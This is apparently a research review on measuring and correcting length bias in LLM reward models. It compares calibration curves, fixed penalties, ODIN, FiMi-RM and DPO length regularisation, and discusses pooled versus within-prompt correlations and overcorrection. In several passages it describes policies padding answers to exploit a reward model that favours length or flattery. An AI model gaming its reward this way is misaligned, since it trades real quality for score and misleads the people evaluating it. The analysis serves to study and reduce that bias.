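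Fitting the correction to different data would have produced different errors. The table shows how much of the bonus remains at each length, assuming answer lengths are spread evenly over the range used for fitting. Only differences within a row matter.

| Answers used for fitting | Slope per word | Left at 100 words | Left at 300 words | Left at 600 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 1 | 3 | 3 |
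| 100 to 300 words | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 300 to 600 words | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 to 600 words | 0.0035 | 0.65 | 1.94 | 0.89 |

The problem is least obvious in the last row, where the fitting data cover every length and the remaining bonus is uncorrelated with length in those data. But the linear correction has replaced a bias toward long answers with a bias toward medium ones. A 300-word answer scores 1.3 points higher than a 100-word answer of equal quality and 1.1 points higher than a 600-word one.

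Zhao and colleagues found a curve of roughly this shape when they developed FiMi-RM. Once their small network had been trained to predict reward from length, the curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then became much flatter and in some cases sloped slightly downward. The curve also reflects real quality, so it would flatten too if the longest answers were rambling and the reward model correctly gave them lower scores. The bend at about 100 tokens comes from reward models trained on one dataset, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and there is no reason to expect it at the same length elsewhere.

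More than half of the answers in that collection lie on the steep part of the curve. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reports a median length of 57 tokens for the chosen answers and 51 for the rejected ones. The answers that a reward model scores in use can be much longer. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues with Qwen2.5-7B, the answers that an ordinary reward model selected from sets of eight averaged 148 tokens, and a policy trained with DPO on that model's preferences wrote 254 on average. A single line fitted to the training answers would have a slope between those of the steep and flat parts, so it would subtract too much for each extra token in the range that the policy had moved into.

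Zhao and colleagues also compared the lengths of the answers that different reward models picked. ODIN, whose loss penalizes only linear correlation with length, chose the longest answers less often and mainly shifted its choices to medium-length ones. FiMi-RM chose more short answers. We would expect this from the last row of the table, although other differences between the two methods could also explain it.

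A flexible curve can match the shape of the length bias within the range of lengths in the fitting data. Zhao and colleagues group the calibration by Huang and colleagues with the linear methods because it fits short straight lines, but a chain of short lines can also follow a bend. Neither a flexible curve nor a chain of lines contains information about lengths missing from the fitting data. A curve fitted to answers of 100 to 300 words would not show that the bonus stops growing at 300.

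### One set of answers for fitting and testing

In the largest test of calibration, Huang and colleagues fitted a curve to each of 33 reward models' public scores for 5,970 RewardBench answers, then measured the Spearman correlation between length and corrected reward on the same answers. The mean absolute correlation across models was 0.293 before calibration and 0.023 after. The fixed penalty of 0.001 per character, which was not fitted to these answers, reduced it only to 0.209.

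The figure of 0.023 is still somewhat informative, because an exact zero was not guaranteed. The identity for straight lines concerns Pearson correlation, while calibration uses a smoothed curve and a rank correlation. Two unrelated quantities measured on 5,970 answers would typically show a correlation of about 0.01 in either direction, and calibration came close to that with the same settings for all 33 reward models. One smooth function of length was evidently enough to remove almost all of the steady rise or fall of reward with length in these data.

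The method also did not succeed by memorizing individual answers. Because RewardBench has few answers at some lengths, Huang and colleagues used a very wide smoothing window, fitting each local line to the nearest 90 percent of the data, which makes the curve too stiff to follow single answers. To test how much data the method needs, they calibrated random subsets containing between 1 and 50 percent of RewardBench and averaged the accuracy over ten draws at each size. The improvement was fairly stable from the smallest subsets, of about 30 pairs, to the largest, whereas a simpler version of the method, which averages the rewards of answers of similar length, improved with more data. A developer can therefore estimate the curve from little data, and if Huang and colleagues had fitted it on half of RewardBench and tested it on the other half, the correlation would probably have been nearly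 as low.

But every subset was a random sample of the same benchmark, with the same mix of prompts, answer lengths and language models writing the answers. The test therefore measures how much the curve varies between samples, not how much it changes between populations of answers, which is the larger worry for anyone who wants to reuse the curve. Huang and colleagues also tried calibration on AlpacaEval and on answers for training policies, but they never applied a curve fitted to one dataset to another.

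If a developer always refits the curve to new data, it never has to transfer. Refitting is practical because fitting a curve to 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on an ordinary processor. This is a fair defense of the method for work with stored answers, though not for scoring single answers as they arrive. Refitting also makes the low correlation between score and length even less informative, because every new batch will show one. Lamparth and colleagues reran calibration on AlpacaEval answers, where the average pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037, and called this a success by construction.

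It is still unclear whether the part of the reward that varied with length was an error, because calibration would have produced the same correlation of 0.023 even if the long answers in RewardBench had fully deserved their higher rewards. The correlation also pools answers to all prompts, and Fein and colleagues object that corrections judged on such a statistic may not carry over to choosing among answers to one prompt. Accuracy on the benchmark's preference labels is a better test because the fit does not use the labels, but the result can depend heavily on the benchmark. When Shinoda and colleagues reran calibration for the reward model FsfairX, accuracy rose by 3.4 points on RewardBench and stayed the same on RM-Bench.

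### The fixed penalty on larger length gaps

Nobody refits the penalty of 0.001 per character to new data, so any failure there is at least visible. On RewardBench, Huang and colleagues found that it improved accuracy notably for such a simple method. They then used eight reward models that had shown a strong length bias to rank 184 language models by their AlpacaEval answers, and compared the rankings with those from human votes and from AlpacaEval's own length-controlled judge. The penalty still improved agreement for most of the reward models, but less reliably. It made internlm2-7b-reward worse and had no effect on Eurus-RM-7b.

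They also measured how easily a language model could change its win rate by writing longer or shorter answers. Five models answered the AlpacaEval prompts normally, concisely and in detail, and they computed the normalized variance of the three win rates. Across the eight reward models, this variance ranged from 12 to 38 percent with the penalty and from 9 to 12 percent with calibration. The comparison favors calibration because its curve was fitted to AlpacaEval answers.

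Huang and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty's weaker results. The first is that reward models differ in scale, which explains why the penalty suits some better than others but not why the same reward model does worse on a second dataset. They attribute that drop to larger differences in length between the answers being compared. In RewardBench, 60 percent of pairs differ by less than 600 characters, compared with fewer than 40 percent in AlpacaEval. The penalty worked well again on their DPO data, where one model wrote all the answers to a prompt and about 80 percent of pairs differed by less than 600 characters.

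Larger gaps would do no harm if the penalty were right. Suppose the reward model's bonus is s per character, the penalty is α, and two answers differ by d characters. The error that remains in the comparison is

(s − α) · d

which is zero for every d if α equals s. If s is 0.0006 and α is 0.001, the penalty overcharges the longer answer by 0.12 points when the gap is 300 characters and by 0.8 when it is 2,000. The first error will seldom change which answer wins, while the second often could. So a penalty that is somewhat wrong everywhere can look acceptable on a benchmark whose pairs have similar lengths. A bonus that levels off would have a similar effect, since the largest gaps tend to involve the longest answers. Huang and colleagues' results do not separate these two possibilities, and they offer the larger gaps only as a likely cause.

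### A reward measured on the policy's own answers

Fitting data and use can also come apart because training changes what the policy writes. Park and colleagues studied this in DPO, which has no separate reward model but does have an implicit one. The formula for the best policy under a given reward can be turned around to give the reward for which a given policy would be best:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

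An answer has a high implicit reward if training has made it much more probable than it was under the starting model. Researchers can compute this reward for any answer and check whether it depends on length, as they would with an ordinary reward.

Park and colleagues trained the language model Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues and on human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. Chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 80 tokens versus 76 in the dialogues and 38 versus 35 in the summaries. The trained models nevertheless wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. In a run on the dialogues, most of the increase came within the first tenth of an epoch.

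They also trained policies with a correction that subtracts α|y| from the reward in the training objective. In the DPO loss, this adds the term α(|chosen| − |rejected|) inside the sigmoid, so a pair has less influence on training when its chosen answer is the longer one and more when it is the shorter one.

On the comparisons used for training, the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length, and with a strong correction the correlation was negative. On answers written by the trained policies, length explained 30 to 46 percent of the variance in the reward (a correlation of 0.55 to 0.68), whether or not the policies were trained with the correction. A developer who checked only the training comparisons would have concluded that longer answers did not earn higher rewards, or even that they earned lower ones.

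However, part of the correlation may come from how the implicit reward is calculated. The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens, and so is the implicit reward. When the policy writes the answer, each token's expected contribution is a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the starting model, which cannot be negative. The total therefore tends to grow with the answer's length, even if the policy has learned nothing about length. An ordinary reward model produces a single score at the end of the answer, so it has no such built-in growth. The 30 to 46 percent is strong evidence that a check on the training data can mislead, but a poor estimate of how much an ordinary reward model's length bias would grow on new answers. It also comes from one model size, two datasets and one value of β.

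The correction was still useful for training. GPT-4 compared 256 answers from each policy with the chosen answers in the data. At the same β, the corrected policies wrote much shorter answers and won about as often as the uncorrected ones. Without the correction, answers were that short only when β was raised to 0.5, which holds the policy close to its starting point. Corrected policies with a smaller β matched those lengths and had win rates almost 20 percent higher on the dialogues and almost 15 percent higher on the summaries.

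## How a pooled length correlation hides differences between groups

A pooled correlation, such as the 0.023 that Huang and colleagues found after calibration, combines the relationship between length and score within each prompt with the relationship across prompts. Longer answers may score higher than shorter answers to the same prompt, while prompts that call for long answers may have lower average scores. These effects can cancel, so the pooled correlation can be zero even if the longest answer to every prompt scores highest.

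### Splitting the covariance

Let every answer belong to a group, such as the answers to one prompt, and let r̄ and ℓ̄ be a group's average reward and average length. For groups of equal size,

Cov(r, ℓ) = average of the groups' own Cov(r, ℓ) + Cov(r̄, ℓ̄) across groups

This split is exact for any set of answers if each covariance is divided by the number of items rather than one less. If the groups differ in size, larger groups count for more. Lamparth and colleagues use the same split, with prompts as the groups, for regressions on several features at once. Correlations do not add up this way, because each is divided by its own standard deviations, but the pooled correlation is still zero whenever the two covariances cancel.

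The table gives three examples, each with two groups of three answers.

| Example | Group A: lengths and rewards | Group B: lengths and rewards | Average covariance within groups | Covariance of group means | Pooled covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite signs | 100, 200, 300 earn 3, 2, 1 | 100, 200, 300 earn 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Masking | 100, 200, 300 earn 1, 2, 3 | 300, 400, 500 earn −1/3, 2/3, 5/3 | 66.7 | −66.7 | 0 |
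| No bias | 100, 200, 300 earn 1, 1, 1 | 300, 400, 500 earn 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

In the example with opposite signs, the reward falls by 1 point per 100 words in A and rises by 1 point per 100 words in B. A might be an arithmetic problem and B a request for an essay. The covariances of −66.7 and 66.7 average to zero and the group means are identical, so the pooled correlation is zero. Every choice in both groups depends entirely on length, but no single linear correction can remove the dependence in both. A penalty of 0.01 per word would remove it in B and double it in A.

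In the masking example, the longest answer in each group earns the highest reward. Group A has an average length of 200 words and an average reward of 2 points. Its answers deviate from those averages by −100, 0 and 100 words and by −1, 0 and 1 points, so the covariance within the group is (100 + 0 + 100) / 3 = 66.7. The covariance within group B is also 66.7. But B's answers are 200 words longer on average and earn 4/3 points less. This difference between the groups adds −66.7 to the pooled covariance, bringing it to zero. A developer who fitted a line to all six answers would find a slope of zero and conclude that the reward model needed no correction.

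In the last example, length has no effect on the reward within either group. B's answers happen to be longer and to have higher rewards, so the pooled correlation is 0.77. The covariance of length and reward is 100 and the variance of the six lengths is 16,667, so the pooled slope is 100 / 16,667 = 0.006 per word. Subtracting 0.006 for each word leaves A's answers with rewards of 0.4, −0.2 and −0.8 and B's with 1.2, 0.6 and 0. The pooled correlation is now zero, but the shortest answer in each group has the highest reward. The correction would pass a pooled test even though it has introduced a bias toward shorter answers into a reward model that had no length bias.

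### The arbitrary level of each prompt's rewards

When the groups are prompts, the covariance of the group means depends partly on an arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards, which training does not determine. For example, if A and B in the masking example are two prompts, adding a constant to all three of B's rewards shifts B's mean reward and can therefore change the covariance.

| B's rewards | Slope within each prompt | Pooled correlation | Pooled slope | Slope within each prompt after subtracting the pooled slope |
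|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| −1/3, 2/3, 5/3 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| −3, −2, −1 | 0.01 | −0.48 | −0.008 | 0.018 |

Training comparisons cannot distinguish these three reward models, yet the same correction repairs one, leaves another unchanged and nearly doubles the bias of the third. Lamparth and colleagues show that this problem is general, because adding a constant to each prompt's rewards does not affect the policy trained on the original reward but can change the policy trained on the corrected one. To fix this, they subtract each prompt's average from both the rewards and the lengths before estimating the slope. The estimate is then 0.01 in every row, and the correction removes the bias each time.

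The last row is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds in every group reverses in the combined data. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) credits Blyth with naming it in 1972, and traces the paradox to the difference between computing a metric over all the data at once and averaging it over separate cases. The masking example is a borderline case, since the relationship vanishes without reversing. The example with opposite signs is a different problem, because the groups' correlations cancel out and averaging them also gives zero.

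### Why selection depends on differences within a prompt

In many cases of Simpson's paradox, deciding whether the combined or the separate figures are right requires a causal argument. For reward models, the choice depends mostly on how developers use the score. Best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, and adding a constant to every reward for a prompt does not change the best policy in reinforcement learning. GRPO also subtracts the average reward of the answers sampled for the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues therefore advise against reporting only pooled statistics for a reward model that will choose among answers to one prompt, and suggest computing both pooled and prompt-centered versions. If the pooled coefficient for length is large and the centered one is small, the dependence lies in differences between prompts, which the policy does not act on.

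There are two exceptions. A developer who scores answers to many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones overall as training examples is comparing answers across prompts. Developers who use PPO often divide rewards by their standard deviation over a batch, and Lamparth and colleagues note that this changes the effective strength of the drift penalty. Large differences between prompts increase that standard deviation, so the same reward has less influence on the policy, although the ranking of answers to each prompt stays the same.

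Corrections also differ in which part of the covariance they act on. The calibration curve, ODIN's loss and FiMi-RM's loss all pool answers to different prompts. The AlpacaEval probe works within prompts, because Fein and colleagues took the two longest and two shortest of the 64 answers to each one. Every prompt contributes equally to the long-answer and short-answer averages, so whatever its answers have in common cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. DIR's classifier also compares answers to the same prompt, but Li and colleagues measured DIR's effect on length bias with a pooled correlation. Some of the remaining correlation may come from differences between prompts that DIR was not designed to remove, in which case the pooled figure understates its effect.

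### Groups larger than a prompt

A within-prompt average over a whole benchmark can still combine tasks on which length has opposite effects. Calculating the average separately for each type of task, domain or language avoids this. Prompts are then nested within groups, and the covariance between prompts splits further into differences among prompts in the same group and differences between groups.

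If a tokenizer splits the same sentence into twice as many tokens in one language as in another, the same preference for content produces half the slope per token in the first language. Correlations calculated within each language avoid this problem, because doubling every length leaves a correlation unchanged.

Correlations are misleading for comparing length bands, because restricting the range of lengths lowers the correlation even if the bias is constant. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 per word, and the part of the reward that depends on everything else has a standard deviation of 1. If lengths have a standard deviation of 100 words, the correlation between length and reward is 0.71. In a band where lengths have a standard deviation of only 25 words, it is 0.24. The slope is the same in both cases, so it is the better statistic for comparing bands.

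Comparisons across models or training stages also need enough answers from each model or stage in the same length band. Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens to find how much of the reward gained in PPO training remained when they compared answers of similar length. On WebGPT and Stack, the trained policy's answers hardly overlapped in length with the starting model's, so they repeated the analysis on policies trained with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model. The share of the gain that remained rose from 2 to 15 percent on WebGPT and from 53 to 57 percent on Stack, but fell from 27 to 19 percent on RLCD. The stronger penalty also changed the policies, so better overlap is only one possible reason for the differences.

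A benchmark may contain answers to the same prompt from several models. If the stronger models write longer answers, reward and length will correlate within prompts even for a reward model that judges only quality. Someone choosing among answers from a single policy needs the correlation among that policy's answers to each prompt, which could be higher or lower than the correlation among answers from several models.

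### Published breakdowns

Fein and colleagues compare types of prompt while holding the reward models and the source of the answers constant. They used 512 AlpacaEval prompts and 807 GSM8K math questions, with 64 answers to each prompt in both sets from the same small model. The table shows the Pearson correlation between uncorrected reward and length within each prompt's 64 answers, averaged over prompts.

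| Reward model | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | 0.030 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.024 |

The length correlation changes sign between the two sets of prompts for three of the five reward models, although one of these correlations is −0.005, which is too close to zero to count as a real reversal. The AllenAI model scores shorter answers slightly higher on open-ended instructions and longer solutions slightly higher on math problems. The smallest Skywork model does the opposite. For either model, a single length adjustment would therefore worsen the length dependence on one of the two sets.

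The within-prompt correlations are much smaller than the pooled ones. On the same AlpacaEval answers, the mean absolute correlation across the five reward models was 0.316 when pooled and 0.103 within prompts, so differences between prompts account for much of the pooled relationship. Calibration brought the pooled figure close to zero but did not lower the within-prompt one. The contrast looks even larger for the AllenAI model, whose pooled correlation on RewardBench 2 was 0.37, but that comparison is less direct because it uses different answers and a Spearman correlation.

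Singhal and colleagues found that length balancing had very different effects on their three datasets. The within-prompt length correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.13 on WebGPT and from 0.55 to −0.09 on Stack, but only from 0.67 to 0.62 on RLCD. The three balanced correlations average 0.13, which makes balancing look successful even though the correlation remains high on RLCD and is slightly negative on the other two. Balancing also reduced accuracy on all three datasets. On WebGPT, accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, which is close to guessing.

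Another change to the data had a more even effect across datasets. Singhal and colleagues added pairs that rank even a rejected answer above one taken from another prompt, which trains the reward model to favor answers that fit the question. The length correlations fell to 0.35, 0.37 and 0.43, while accuracy rose slightly on WebGPT and Stack and stayed at 80 percent on RLCD. All of these figures come from different reward models on different data, so they do not show how one reward model behaves across domains.

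Li and colleagues report that DIR's accuracy on RM-Bench is 95.1 percent on safety, 68.9 on chat, 61.8 on math and 51.6 on code. The pooled length correlation covers all four domains, so it combines one where the reward model is nearly always right with one where it is barely better than chance. The relationship between length and reward could easily differ between those two.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) provides indirect evidence from training. The starting model's AlpacaEval answers averaged 668 tokens. After reinforcement learning with a reward model, the average was 400 tokens when the training prompts were math problems, 528 when they came from the web, 665 for a mixture of math and chat, and 729 for chat alone. These are lengths, not correlations, and the policy may have learned a terser style from the math problems. But the effect of reward-model training on length still depends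 heavily on the prompts, so a test on one type of prompt is a poor guide to the others.

### Estimating the dependence within prompts

The simplest estimator is a regression with prompt fixed effects, meaning that each prompt has its own intercept. It gives the same slope as centering the data by prompt:

s = Σ (ℓ − ℓ̄)(r − r̄) / Σ (ℓ − ℓ̄)²

Here ℓ̄ and r̄ are the average length and reward of the answers to the same prompt, and the sums run over all answers. For preference data with two answers per prompt, this amounts to regressing the difference in reward on the difference in length, with no intercept. A correlation within a single pair would be useless because it can only be 1 or −1.

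The average within-prompt correlation counts every prompt equally, while the fixed-effects slope gives more weight to prompts whose answers vary more in length. A prompt with a standard deviation of 100 words counts 25 times as much in the slope as one with a standard deviation of 20. If the two statistics disagree, reward probably depends on length differently in prompts whose answers vary widely in length than in those whose answers vary little.

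A mixed model can estimate that variation directly:

r = a + uₓ + (s + vₓ)(ℓ − ℓ̄) + error

The term uₓ is the level of rewards for prompt x, and vₓ is the difference between that prompt's slope and the average slope s. The model treats both as random draws and estimates how widely they vary. In the example with opposite signs, s would be zero but the spread of vₓ would be large. Centering length by prompt matters because differences between prompts can otherwise affect the estimate of s.

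Lamparth and colleagues used a simpler mixed model to study how length relates to flattery, and their results show how much the treatment of prompts can matter. They analyzed 14,375 responses by eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Responses that endorsed the poster were 73 characters shorter than the others when the mixed model had random intercepts for the language models only, and 125 characters shorter when it had fixed effects for the language models and a random intercept for each post.

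Confidence intervals should also account for the grouping. The AlpacaEval test has 64 answers to each of 512 prompts, or 32,768 in total, but they are not independent, because answers to the same prompt resemble one another. If rewards and lengths differed only between prompts, there would be 512 independent observations, and the standard error of a pooled correlation near zero would be 0.044 instead of the 0.0055 expected from 32,768 independent answers. A bootstrap over prompts accounts for this dependence. It draws 512 prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the answers to each, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the results form the interval.

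### Noise, worst groups and many comparisons

A correlation from a single prompt is noisy. If reward and length are unrelated, its standard error with n answers is about 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.13 for 64 answers and 0.38 for eight. A correlation of 0.2 for one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the reward model favors length on that prompt. Averaging over 512 prompts reduces the standard error to 0.13 / √512, or about 0.006, and for the 807 GSM8K questions it is about 0.004. By this measure, the value of −0.005 for Skywork-Qwen-8B is consistent with zero.

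Those standard errors assume that the true correlation is the same for every prompt. Suppose instead that the measured correlations have a standard deviation of 0.24 across prompts. Noise alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.126, so the true correlations would have a standard deviation of √(0.24² − 0.126²), or about 0.20. If the 512 prompts are treated as a sample of possible prompts, the standard error of their average correlation is about 0.011. Even so, the small GSM8K correlations of 0.030 for the AllenAI model and −0.024 for the smallest Skywork model would be between two and three standard errors from zero.

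Averaging the absolute values of the single-prompt correlations stops positive and negative prompts from cancelling, but with 64 answers per prompt, noise alone would produce an average of 0.10 even for a reward model that ignores length. It is better to report the signed average with an estimate of the real variation, as in the calculation above. Fein and colleagues compute their mean absolute correlation differently. They average the signed correlations over prompts for each reward model, take the absolute value of each average, and then average over the five models. This prevents reward models with opposite biases from cancelling, but prompts with opposite length dependences can still cancel.

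It is worth reporting the length correlation for the worst task type or domain separately. Singhal and colleagues' balanced reward models had an average correlation of 0.13, but the correlation on RLCD was 0.62. However, the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too large. Suppose a benchmark has 20 domains with 25 prompts each and 64 answers per prompt, and length has no effect in any domain. Each domain's average correlation has a standard error of about 0.025, and the most extreme of the 20 will typically be about 0.055 from zero. A researcher who tests each domain at the 5 percent level has a 64 percent chance of at least one false positive.

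A Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.25 percent, so an average would have to be about 0.076 from zero to be significant. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit of a Skywork reward model that used this correction. Across five topics, the audit tested 17 attributes of answers and found 10 that the reward model favored and a language-model judge disfavored. Another approach is to find the worst group on half of the prompts and estimate its correlation on the other half. Neither approach can detect a correlation in a group that nobody defined.

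### What an average over prompts can still hide

Even for a single prompt, the correlation between reward and length can miss an effect on best-of-N selection, because it describes all the answers while best-of-N picks only the one with the highest reward. Suppose five equally good answers of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words receive rewards of 2, 2, 1, 0 and 3. The correlation is zero, but best-of-N selects the longest answer. Comparing the selected answer's length with the average length of the N candidates measures the effect on selection more directly.

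A small correlation can also have a noticeable effect when N is large. If rewards and lengths are roughly normally distributed, the best of 64 answers has a reward about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. The number of standard deviations by which its length exceeds the mean is, on average, 2.3 times the correlation. For Skywork-Llama-8B, whose correlation on AlpacaEval is 0.134, this is 0.31 standard deviations, or 6 words if the standard deviation of the candidates' lengths is 20 words and 62 words if it is 200.

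For reinforcement learning, the slope of reward against length matters more than the correlation, because policy updates depend on the size of reward differences. Adding random noise to every score would lower the correlation within every prompt but leave the expected increase in reward for an extra 100 words unchanged. The reward would appear less dependent on length while measuring quality less accurately.

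A near-zero average correlation can also hide a dependence on length that appears only when quality is held constant. The four newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalize correct math solutions that a language model has padded, yet their within-question correlations between length and reward on ordinary GSM8K samples lie between −0.024 and 0.030. One possible reason is that padding made the solutions much longer, and ordinary samples may rarely differ that much in length. Another is that the ordinary samples include both right and wrong solutions. If right solutions tend to be longer, a reward for correctness could offset a penalty for length. Researchers can check the second explanation on math problems by calculating the correlation separately for right and wrong solutions. Open-ended instructions have no answer key, so the same check would need independent judgments of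 quality.

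## When longer answers are better: testing for overcorrection

Zero correlation between reward and length is the right target only if longer answers are, on average, no better than shorter ones. If they are better, a correction that reaches zero has also removed the part of the correlation that reflects quality, and short answers will start to score higher than better long ones.

### What extra length can earn

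Suppose people value each useful fact in an answer at 1 point and do not care about length itself. In the fitting data, answers to the same prompt gain one useful fact for every 50 extra words on average. A reward model that scores these answers perfectly has a slope of 0.02 points per word, so a developer has to subtract 0.02 points per word to bring the slope to zero. The corrected model then penalizes any useful fact that takes more than 50 words to state. A fact that takes 30 words adds 0.4 points to the score, and one that takes 80 words lowers it by 0.6.

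Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. They divide an answer's quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and freedom from toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure as conditional entropy and which grows with length.

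A test of this division on AlpacaEval used GPT-4 both to write the answers and to judge them. Repeating an answer three times made it longer without adding information, and its win rate against the ordinary answer fell below 50 percent. Answers that GPT-4 had filled with broad, unrelated details also lost. But answers won more often than ordinary ones when GPT-4 was asked for thorough detail, and less often when it was asked for brevity.

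So GPT-4 does not reward every kind of length, but its verdicts alone cannot show whether the extra detail in this experiment was worth having. Dubois and colleagues had found the same pattern and treated it as a distortion to remove. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, which asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 500 words, while people preferred a much shorter one.

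### The case for neutrality

Huang and colleagues assume in their calibration that average quality is the same at every length. A long answer can still be better than a short one in any particular case, as long as these differences average out.

Neutrality also has a practical advantage once a policy trains on the reward. In the example above, length is a fair sign of information because the writers wrote more when they had more to say. If the reward model rewards length itself, a policy can raise its score by padding, and length stops indicating how much information an answer contains. A reward model that recognizes useful facts directly loses nothing by ignoring length. This is a good reason not to reward padding, but requiring zero correlation between reward and length goes further, because it also removes the reward that longer answers get for containing more useful facts.

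Hu and colleagues favor neutrality about length when comparing models. A prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval from 50 to 70.16 percent, so a model's rank can depend heavily on how much it writes. Their alternative benchmark, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a reference answer in the same length range. This avoids deciding how much length is worth, but it can't show whether an answer should have been longer.

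Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail for particular sets of prompts. If every prompt ended with a request to be as concise as possible, better answers would tend to be shorter, and the ideal correlation would be negative. They handle this by adjusting γ, the share of the fitted curve that they subtract. On RewardBench, where the better answer is more often the shorter one, the best average accuracy came at γ = 1.4, which subtracts more than the whole curve. A developer therefore needs to know something about the prompts before choosing γ, and cannot learn it from the correlation.

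They also varied γ from 0 to 1 when scoring answers for DPO. In all four combinations of policy and reward model, the length-controlled win rate was highest at γ = 1. In one, it rose from 41.8 to 51.4 percent while the average answer shrank from 2,404 to 1,867 characters. But the length-controlled win rate is a poor test for overcorrection because it removes the judge's preference for longer answers whether or not the extra length was useful. It may therefore fall only slightly when a policy starts to leave out useful detail.

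### Human preference as the target

A developer can measure how often people prefer the longer answer and aim for the same rate, instead of trying to remove any preference for length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a plainer and a wordier version of an answer to each of 100 questions from Chatbot Arena. Three people judged every pair. For each of four reward models and three language-model judges, the researchers calculated how often it preferred the wordier answer and how often it disagreed with the human majority. On average, the models preferred the wordier answer in 60.1 percent of pairs.

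Both figures matter, because two rates can match by chance. If people prefer the longer answer in 40 of 100 pairs and a reward model scores it higher in 40 different pairs, the rates are identical but the model's ranking differs from people's in 80 pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the original chosen answer beat a wordier version of the rejected one. Disagreement with people over length fell by 3.4 percentage points. The same method sometimes overcorrected for other features. Disagreement rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for list formatting and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for flattery. The researchers explain that the reward models had already favored lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often. Every new training pair counts against the feature, so the pairs don't indicate when the correction should stop. The same could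 happen with length in a reward model that has no preference for long answers to begin with.

Human preference is a flawed target, most clearly when it comes to flattery. People chose the flattering answer about half the time, and few developers would want a reward model to match that. Raters who skim may also choose a longer answer because it looks thorough. Training a reward model to match them helps it predict their choices but doesn't necessarily help it judge quality.

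### When a lower correlation costs accuracy

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) examine the effects of corrections that suppress length uniformly. They trained reward models based on Vicuna-7B on WebGPT's human comparisons in four ways: without a correction, on length-balanced data, with ODIN's separate heads for quality and length, and with their own adaptive method. They then divided the test pairs by whether the annotator had chosen the shorter answer.

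| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Correlation of reward with length | Errors when the shorter answer was chosen (%) | Errors on all other pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 62.2 | 0.51 | 64.2 | 19.5 |
| Length-balanced data | 59.1 | −0.11 | 37.2 | 44.3 |
| ODIN | 57.9 | −0.07 | 39.1 | 45.1 |
| Adaptive | 63.2 | −0.02 | 46.6 | 30.5 |

Balancing and ODIN brought the correlation close to zero, but overall accuracy fell by about 3 and 4 points. Errors more than doubled on pairs where the annotator had not chosen the shorter answer. Bu and colleagues call these pairs length-sensitive and conclude that the corrections overcorrect.

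The data don't fully support the name, because an annotator may have chosen a longer answer for being correct rather than for being long. The doubling is also weaker evidence than it looks. A rule that always picks the longer answer would make no errors on pairs in which the longer answer was chosen, and the uncorrected reward model was partly following that rule. Any correction that stops it from doing so, even a perfect one, will increase errors on those pairs. Comparing the last two columns is more informative. A reward model that ignored length should make errors about equally often in both groups, if the groups are equally hard. Before correction, the error rate was 45 points lower when the longer answer was chosen. With the two uniform corrections, it was 6 to 7 points higher, which suggests a mild overcorrection.

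The loss of accuracy is also ambiguous, because the test labels come from the same kind of annotators as the training labels. If these annotators favored length for its own sake, a corrected reward model's scores will match their choices less often but track quality better. If they favored longer answers for their content, the corrections made the scores a worse measure of quality. Singhal and colleagues report that always choosing the longer answer would match the annotators' choices on 55.7 percent of WebGPT pairs. ODIN's accuracy of 57.9 percent is only slightly higher, so its corrected scores predicted these choices only weakly.

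### A length term that depends on the prompt

Bu and colleagues' adaptive method starts from the idea that some questions call for longer answers than others. They contrast a request to explain something as if to a five-year-old with a question about what gives garlic its spice. Their reward model has the same two heads as ODIN, r_Q for quality and r_L for length, but it keeps the length head after training and adds a third head that reads only the prompt and produces a weight w(x):

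r(x, y) = r_Q(x, y) + w(x) · r_L(x, y)

The weight w(x) is the same for both answers in a pair. When it is near zero, the comparison depends almost entirely on the quality head, and when it is large, the longer answer gains an advantage. The main Bradley–Terry loss applies to the combined reward, so training raises the weight for types of prompt where being longer helps predict the annotators' choices. Additional losses separate the quality and length heads, as in ODIN, and train each to predict preferences on its own.

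The adaptive reward model had the highest accuracy on WebGPT, but it led the uncorrected model by only 1 point, which would be about one standard error on 2,000 test pairs. Of the four models, it would look the most neutral judged by correlation with length alone, since its correlation was the closest to zero. However, its errors still leaned clearly toward longer answers, at 46.6 against 30.5 percent.

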